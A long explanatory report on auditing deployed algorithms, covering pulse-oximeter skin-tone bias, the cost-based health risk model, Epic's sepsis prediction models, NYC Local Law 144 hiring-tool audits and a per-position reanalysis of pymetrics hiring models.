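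Lipnick and colleagues called the draft a significant improvement but found it too strict in some ways and too lax in others. They thought that only one or two manufacturers could run studies with 150 people any time soon, so the requirement could raise prices and reduce access to oximeters. They would let the number vary with the device. They also wanted the FDA to ban hand-warming, and they objected that the rules would accept a study in which only 12.5% of volunteers had objectively dark skin. They added that the limits on bias rested largely on preliminary data from one or two oximeters.

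Their point about cost is serious, because a cheap oximeter with a known error is better than none in a clinic that can't afford blood tests. But it is less persuasive as a reason to keep testing small groups, because the draft lets manufacturers save money by stopping a test early if the results are clear.

The FDA has still not finalised its draft guidance on oximeters. Its plans for fiscal 2026 listed the guidance only as "under construction". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, which means the agency will do it if resources permit. Even the final version will be a recommendation without the force of law.

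ISO has moved faster, publishing the third edition of its standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), in April. The new edition requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin tones, lowers the maximum pooled error and makes manufacturers determine the difference in bias between skin tones.

Pooled figures remain common in advertising. In July 2026 Philips promoted a newly cleared sensor as having an error of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones", according to *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026). The result is good, and nothing suggests that the sensor is biased. But if random error were 1.2 points, a bias of 2.1 points in a quarter of the volunteers would still give a pooled error of about 1.6, so buyers should ask for the figures by skin tone.

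### Watches and wellness oximeters

Most oximeters that people buy for themselves go through none of this. The FDA does not review devices sold for "general wellness", sport or aviation before they reach the public, and according to its announcement of the draft, the new recommendations won't cover them either. Whether a device needs clearance depends on what the manufacturer says it is for. The first fingertip oximeter that the FDA cleared for medical use and over-the-counter sale, Masimo's MightySat Medical, arrived only in February 2024.

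Buyers may not notice the distinction. Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School told Undark that people with a respiratory illness might use an over-the-counter oximeter to decide whether to seek care, without knowing it may not work well on their skin. As with health chatbots, a warning that the product is not for medical use won't stop people from relying on it.

Evidence on watches and other wearables is thinner than on hospital devices. Light can't easily pass through the wrist, so a watch measures reflected light, often while the wearer is moving. *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap* notes that motion and poor blood flow probably amplify oximeter errors, and calls for studies of how dark skin adds to these problems. Existing comparisons suggest that wearables can overestimate oxygen in both light and dark skin, but the comparisons show no significant bias by skin tone in pulse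 rate. A watch that measures pulse equally well for everyone may therefore still give some wearers misleading oxygen readings. Its manufacturer can sell it as a wellness product without submitting any blood-sample data to the FDA.

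## Health risk models checked against patients' records

Researchers found the oximeters' errors in hospital by comparing readings with blood tests already in patients' files. They can use similar records to check the risk models that hospitals run on their patients. A record usually contains the score, when it was produced, what the staff did next and what happened to the patient. A test before release can measure accuracy on old data, but only records from a model in use can show how it performs on a particular hospital's patients, at the threshold the staff chose, and whether its warnings come before doctors have spotted the problem.

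Records also have weaknesses that controlled tests avoid. Auditors working from records can't change one factor while holding the rest constant, so a gap between groups could come from the model, differences in care or the illnesses themselves. Staff who act on a score may also change the outcome that an auditor would use to judge it.

### A model that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use a risk model to rank the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial model. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied models of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

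The team had the model's inputs, its scores and later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

The model was designed to predict each patient's medical spending in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the model's calibration only against spending would have cleared it.

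A check of selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the model selected them at a higher rate than white patients. The impact ratio for white patients works out at 0.63, so they would count as the disadvantaged group under the four-fifths rule. The model also didn't use race as an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing risk scores with illness. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol than white patients with the same score.

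### How the target produced the gap

A made-up example shows the mechanism. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year in group A but only $1,600 in group B, because members of B get less of the care they need. Let $h$ be a patient's number of conditions and $c$ the spending per condition in that patient's group. A model that predicts spending perfectly gives the patient a score of $c\,h$. If the programme takes everyone with predicted spending of at least $T$, the patient gets in when

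$$c\,h \ge T, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad h \ge \frac{T}{c}$$

With $T$ at $8,000, a member of A needs four conditions and a member of B needs five. Every prediction in this example is correct, so more data or a better algorithm would not help.

In the real data, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination, but the records can't show how much each contributes. They cite a separate trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those with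 Black doctors took up more preventive care, and this result is much better evidence of a cause than any comparison of records.

Predicting cost was reasonable because the programmes exist partly to save money, insurers record spending reliably, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used models by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on some services, such as primary care. The patients who would cost the most would therefore not necessarily benefit the most.

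The study's best-known result, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The team replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual number of conditions, which a model has to predict. When the team trained new models on different targets, the change was smaller, though still large. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

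| Target | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. These figures give a more realistic estimate of the effect of changing the target than the 46.5% does.

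Doctors' judgement corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients predicted to be sickest at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

### The repair

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was a test on the company's data and did not measure any change in who received care. When the paper appeared,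 the researchers were working with the company, unpaid, to build improvements into a later version.

Researchers have since used the case to develop methods for finding such problems. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) reports a method that identified the least biased of the three targets from the records of 1,024 patients. An auditor could obtain that many records, but would still need to think of a better target and have data on it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) studies the choice of inputs in the same kind of programme. Inputs matter because a patient's past specialist visits, for example, may improve a forecast of spending while mostly reflecting who has access to specialists.

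### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals use patient record software made by Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that regularly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Studies of the model mostly report its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

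Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, based on three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The table shows the results at a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

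| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Much of the difference from Epic's figures came from how sepsis was defined and dated. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.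 Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical value.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. A higher threshold would indeed reduce false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at the lower one. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on it. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, if a hospital has the staff to check 38 patients to find each one.

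A second Michigan study tested whether the model relied on signs of doctors' suspicions. It covered about 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), the AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Orders for tests and treatments go into the record, so the model could perform well by detecting that a doctor was already worried. An auditor without the times of the scores and orders would have seen only an AUC of 0.87.

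Even a rather inaccurate model can help, though, if it gets staff to act sooner. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, describes a study at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, in which Epic's warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes without increasing harmful treatment. The study was a randomised trial in an emergency department, so it is stronger evidence of benefit there than an AUC, but it doesn't show that the alerts helped on the wards in Michigan.

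### The revised model

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). It released the new model in August 2022. The model now predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients' records.

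In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems, all of which had tuned the model. The researchers set each health system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
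| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new model beat the old one in every system, where the old model's AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision 7% to 14%. When the team counted only scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, the new model kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, an improvement on the old model's most important weakness.

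The last row of the table makes the results less impressive. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the team left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. Doctors may already have recognised sepsis in many of these patients, but the model gave no usable warning for them.

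False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours, although muting repeated alerts reduces the total.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) showed how much the result depends on what an auditor counts in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They used 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where the new model ran without staff seeing its scores. Counting each stay once, by its highest relevant score, gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. Checking each hour whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alert could silence a later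 correct one.

Counting by stay makes the model look better because patients without sepsis usually leave within hours, so the model has little time to raise a false alarm about them. It also leaves out false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Nurses have to respond to those too, so the hourly figures are closer to what staff experience. Tuning the model, which these hospitals had not done, might have improved both results.

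As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### From one hospital to the next

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside tests of Epic's models. The table compares the average AUC in those tests with Epic's own figures. It covers the original sepsis model, not the revised one.

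| Model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (original model) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model performed well when checked, so a developer's figures aren't always too high. For end-of-life care, the gap between the developer's figures and the outside results is partly due to the choice of patients. Two of the three outside tests covered only cancer patients, who are more alike and so harder to rank by risk. The third, on older adults in general, gave a result of 0.82.

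Averages also hide large differences between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a test of the original sepsis model at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The AUCs that Patel and colleagues collected for these hospitals range from 0.54 to 0.72. The model had its two lowest AUCs at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients.

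Fairness results may not carry over between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. But 90% of the Black patients with sepsis in their study were at Emory and MetroHealth, where the model worked best, compared with 37% of the white patients with sepsis. Even if the model performed equally well for both races within each hospital, its average AUC would be about 0.90 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients. With a different set of hospitals, the same model could appear to work better for white patients.

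The threshold matters too, because each hospital chooses its own. Tuttle and colleagues reported results by age at a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point:

| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays with sepsis | 54 | 445 | 550 |
| Miss rate | 65% | 41% | 33% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 9% | 32% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The model has its lowest AUC among the oldest patients, but it misses cases most often among the youngest, who tend to get low scores and rarely cross a threshold set for everyone. A hospital that raised the threshold to reduce false alarms would miss even more young patients.

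The model missed 40% of sepsis cases in Black patients and 37% in white patients. But the test included only 77 hospital stays by Black patients with sepsis, so it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was about 16 percentage points or wider. The result doesn't rule out a gap that would matter to patients.

### When the model changes its own evidence

Drift can also change a model's performance within one hospital. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration in hospitals* (2026) describes a covid-19 diagnosis model whose AUC was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. Some of this variation may be chance, and a hospital that checked only once could have recorded any of these values.

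To monitor drift, a hospital needs to know which patients were ill, but it often knows this only for those whom staff investigated. In the Sepsis-3 records in Wong, Currey and colleagues' study, patients count as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis and the model flags 60 of them. If staff investigate all 60 but only half of the other 40, the records show 80 cases. The model's measured detection rate is then 75% (60 of 80), although the true rate is 60%.

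Successful treatment has the opposite effect. Suppose the model warns about 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, so its precision is 20%. If prompt treatment saves half of the 200, only 100 deteriorate and the records show a precision of 10%. More generally, if $v$ is the true precision and treatment prevents a share $e$ of the bad outcomes,

$$\text{recorded precision} = v\,(1-e)$$

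When a model's warning leads to treatment that prevents harm, the patient's records can make the warning look like a false alarm. A hospital might then switch off a model that was working. Or the developer might retrain it on these records, and the new version would learn to rate such patients as low risk.

The same effect can distort a comparison between groups. If 20% of flagged patients in each of two groups would have a bad outcome without treatment, but treatment prevents half of those outcomes in the first group and a quarter in the second, recorded precision is 10% in the first and 15% in the second. The model then looks less reliable for the group that received better care, even though its warnings were equally accurate for both.

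Hospitals can avoid most of these problems by hiding a model's scores at first, as the Boston hospitals did, so that staff can't react to them. The records still leave out cases that nobody recognised, and hiding the scores delays any benefit. The four health systems in Wong, Currey and colleagues' study couldn't do this because they already relied on sepsis alerts. The team instead compared sepsis rates before and after the switch and found no significant change, which makes a large distortion less likely. Obermeyer and colleagues faced a similar problem, because the care programme could have improved the health of the patients it enrolled, but several checks ruled out a large effect. A randomised trial is the best way to test whether the alerts improve care, but few hospitals could run one after every update.

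### How often hospitals check

In 2025, 69% of US hospitals used predictive AI, according to a national survey analysed by Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. The most recent figures on monitoring are a year older. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports the following shares among hospitals that used machine learning in their record systems:

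| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Monitoring after release | not reported | 58.1% |

The trend is good, but these self-reported figures probably overstate how much hospitals know. As *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) explains, the survey asked what proportion of a hospital's models had undergone each check on local data, and researchers counted hospitals that answered "most" or "all". A hospital could be counted whether it ran a single calculation or a continuous programme.

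A hospital that wants to check for bias may also have too few cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap in the share of cases missed, it would need roughly 800 stays by Black patients with sepsis. The Boston hospitals had 77 in two and a half months, and at that rate collecting 800 would take more than two years. By then the model or the patients may have changed. Epic could pool counts from hundreds of hospitals much faster, but the accuracy figures it has reported for each version of its sepsis model come from three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a video meeting with Epic's staff as the source for the revised version's figures.

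## Hiring tools re-examined after their bias audits

Hiring tools are only borderline safety-critical, but New York City's Local Law 144 has produced a public collection of mandatory audits, which outsiders have gathered and whose results they have checked. The vendor pymetrics also gave researchers the records of about four million real applications, so two earlier, favourable checks of its tools can be compared with what happened to the applicants.

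### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or make recommendations about applicants, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

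The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires employers that use a qualifying tool to get a bias audit from an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, with up to 23 ratios per audit. The summary must state the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

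Some tools only score applicants and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor of such a tool calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the employer's real cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scorers are 16 men and four women. If the employer interviews only those 20, the impact ratio for women is 4/16 = 0.25, while the published audit shows 1.00.

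No audit result counts as a failure under New York City's law. The city's rules include a made-up audit of a "culture fit" score in which 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no particular action whatever an audit finds. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, so a published low ratio could help someone sue. The federal vote to rescind the four-fifths rule doesn't change how the impact ratio is calculated, because the city's own rules define it.

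### What 116 audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city kept no central list that they could find, and some companies had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one. The team ended up with 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published any. (Two of the six researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union, which has argued for stronger audits.)

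Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and another 16% used test data. The team couldn't tell which the rest used. The law allows test data when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, but the city has set no threshold for significance and no standards for test data. In some audits, a random number function in the programming language Python generated the applicants' scores, so the results would have been much the same for any tool. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

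Auditors who use real records may pool them across employers. An employer that already uses a tool can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data, and the audit doesn't have to show how much. Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical figures in reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, which all used HireVue's tools and the same auditor, DCI Consulting Group. The reports probably drew on the same analyses. This is legal, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell from its audit how JetBlue's own applicants fared.

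At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This doesn't mean that half of the tools are biased, because an audit with up to 23 ratios, some for very small groups, has many chances to produce a low one by accident. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool favoured white applicants over a non-white group by more than the four-fifths rule allows. In the rest, the groups that did best and worst varied without a clear pattern, so chance probably accounts for some of them. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

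Some auditors also departed from the city's formula, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. An impact ratio calculated this way cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of audits had a ratio above 1, so the auditor must have divided by something smaller. A smaller divisor makes every other group look better. If the most selected group has a rate of 60% and the auditor divides by 50%, a group with a rate of 45% gets a ratio of 0.90 rather than 0.75.

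Companies still advertised the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently left out the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI, where most of Lam and colleagues work, states in its reports whether a tool "passed". It did so even in two audits of Eightfold's matching model that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by BABL AI in which a tool had failed in any respect. Lam and colleagues still make a good case for a clear verdict, but the data behind it need to meet a minimum standard.

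### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some of the applicants the tool had assessed. In several audits, more applicants had missing data than known data. *Towards Using AI Bias Audits As Inputs For Red Teaming and Performance* (Ogbanufe, 2026) also found that the share of missing data ranged from under 3% in some reports to over 50% in others. City guidance forbids auditors to infer missing race data, for example from names.

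Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could move each result. Suppose a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and another $x$ applicants are of unknown group. If all $x$ belong to the group, its selection rate is lowest when the tool rejected every one of them and highest when it selected them all:

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

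Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

The city's rules include a sample audit in which the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), the group with the highest selection rate, so the reported ratio is 0.84. The tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If race was missing for all 250 and all were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would be between 170/640 = 26.6% and 420/640 = 65.6%, depending on how many of the 250 were selected. Under the less extreme assumption that the missing applicants have the same racial mix as the known ones, about 38 of them are Black.

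| Assumption about the 250 people | Lowest impact ratio | Highest impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All are Black | 0.51 | 1.27 |
| 38 are Black | 0.77 | 0.94 |

Gerchick and colleagues applied the first assumption to the published audits that gave the necessary counts and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the second assumption, 28% could have been. Even the 28% is a worst case, because it still assumes that the tool rejected every missing member of the group. If the missing applicants were selected at the same rate as the known members of their groups, the ratios wouldn't change. Neither percentage estimates how many tools are biased, but they show that a reported ratio of 0.84 is compatible with a wide range of true ratios. The range is wider still, because the formula holds the other groups' selection rates fixed.

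Reporting how many applicants of unknown group the tool selected would narrow the range, and it would be easy because the employer or vendor usually knows the number. Suppose the tool had selected 120 of the 250. In the worst case for Black applicants, all 130 of those rejected would be Black and none of the 120 selected would be. With the white selection rate held fixed as before, the impact ratio would be 170/520 divided by 51.7%, or 0.63, so the 0.51 in the table would no longer be possible. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require reporting both the number of unknown-group applicants selected and the range.

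### Employers who published nothing

The published audits may also overrepresent favorable results. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checks and follow-up emails, the team had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

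Nobody outside the companies can know whether the 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a hiring tool, may use one but have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may have an audit that it chose not to publish. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", where outsiders can count the companies that comply but not those that don't. Two employers can use the same model, yet only one may have to publish an audit because the other says it gives the model's score less weight.

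There is some direct evidence that audit results have been withheld. In a companion study, auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post the results. In the auditors' experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios Wright and colleagues collected fell below the rule's 0.8 threshold. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

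Employers also have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine. Wright and colleagues can't prove that this happens often, but the auditors' accounts fit the lopsided results well.

Enforcement has done little to counter this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.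 When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department responsible.

Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the public posting of results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out such audits. The 32 companies came from researchers' and campaigners' lists of employers with published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover companies that published no audits.

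The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. That argument is weak because most test complaints were misdirected. The city fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, including better handling of complaints and more technical help with reviewing audits. But it declined to look for violations on its own initiative or to investigate fully the 17 possible violations the Comptroller had found, so nobody has established how many were real. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

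### Two favourable checks of pymetrics

Pymetrics, acquired in 2022, screened applicants with online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and planning. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in Pymetrics' database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 were rated "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend". The model therefore scored applicants on how closely they resembled current staff, which may not indicate how well they would do the job.

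Pymetrics took bias seriously by the standards of its industry. It said that it adjusted every model before release to avoid adverse impact, and it allowed outside checks. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of the company's models. In a 2021 audit that pymetrics funded, external researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Pymetrics's own study, published in 2023, compared selection rates for many demographic groups and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. Two of the audit's eight authors, Lewis Baker and Frida Polli, also worked on the 2023 study.

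Neither check was a Local Law 144 audit, and both may have been accurate about what they tested. But seven models were a small sample of the 555 in Bommasani and colleagues' data. If one model in ten had a problem, a random sample of seven would miss all the problem models almost half the time. A constraint applied during training also doesn't guarantee the same result later, because applicants for a particular job may differ from the people whose data the company used. The vendor's own study used real outcomes but pooled them across all jobs and employers.

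### One position at a time

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. They first repeated the pooled calculation and, like the vendor, found that every group's impact ratio exceeded 0.8. They then tested each position separately, the level at which US guidelines define adverse impact. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and counted a position as showing adverse impact only if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

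| Group | Overall selection rate | Overall impact ratio | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

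The 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions that had enough data, out of 1,746 in total. Those 82 positions attracted many applicants, so they received 25.9% of the applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320.

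Analyzing race and sex together showed more adverse impact on some applicants. Of the applications from Black women, 43.8% went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Only 1.75% of positions had adverse impact on women as a whole, so an audit by sex alone would have found little.

### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose two jobs each attract 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The model for the first job favours A, and the model for the second favours B by the same amount.

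| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.63 |
| Job 2 | 50% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Both jobs | 65% | 65% | 1.00 |

*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by Stanford's institute for AI research (HAI), explains the pymetrics result with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. The tool violates the four-fifths rule for both jobs, but an audit that pools them shows no disparity.

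Exact cancellation is probably not the main explanation, because hardly any pymetrics positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Pooling jobs can also hide a gap by diluting it. Suppose nine equal-sized jobs select 60% of both groups, and a tenth selects 60% of group A but 30% of group B. The overall rates are then 60% and 57%, so the pooled ratio is 0.95, even though the tenth job selects B applicants at half the rate of A applicants.

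Pooling results across jobs can also suggest bias when no individual job is biased. Suppose one job selects 80% of applicants and another selects 20%, regardless of group, and that groups A and B each have 100 applicants. If 80 people from group A but only 20 from group B apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 68% and 32%, a ratio of 0.47.

Grouping similar jobs can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled positions by broad occupation, only architecture and engineering had impact ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Management had a ratio of 0.87 for Black applicants, but 14.7% of management positions with enough data had adverse impact on them.

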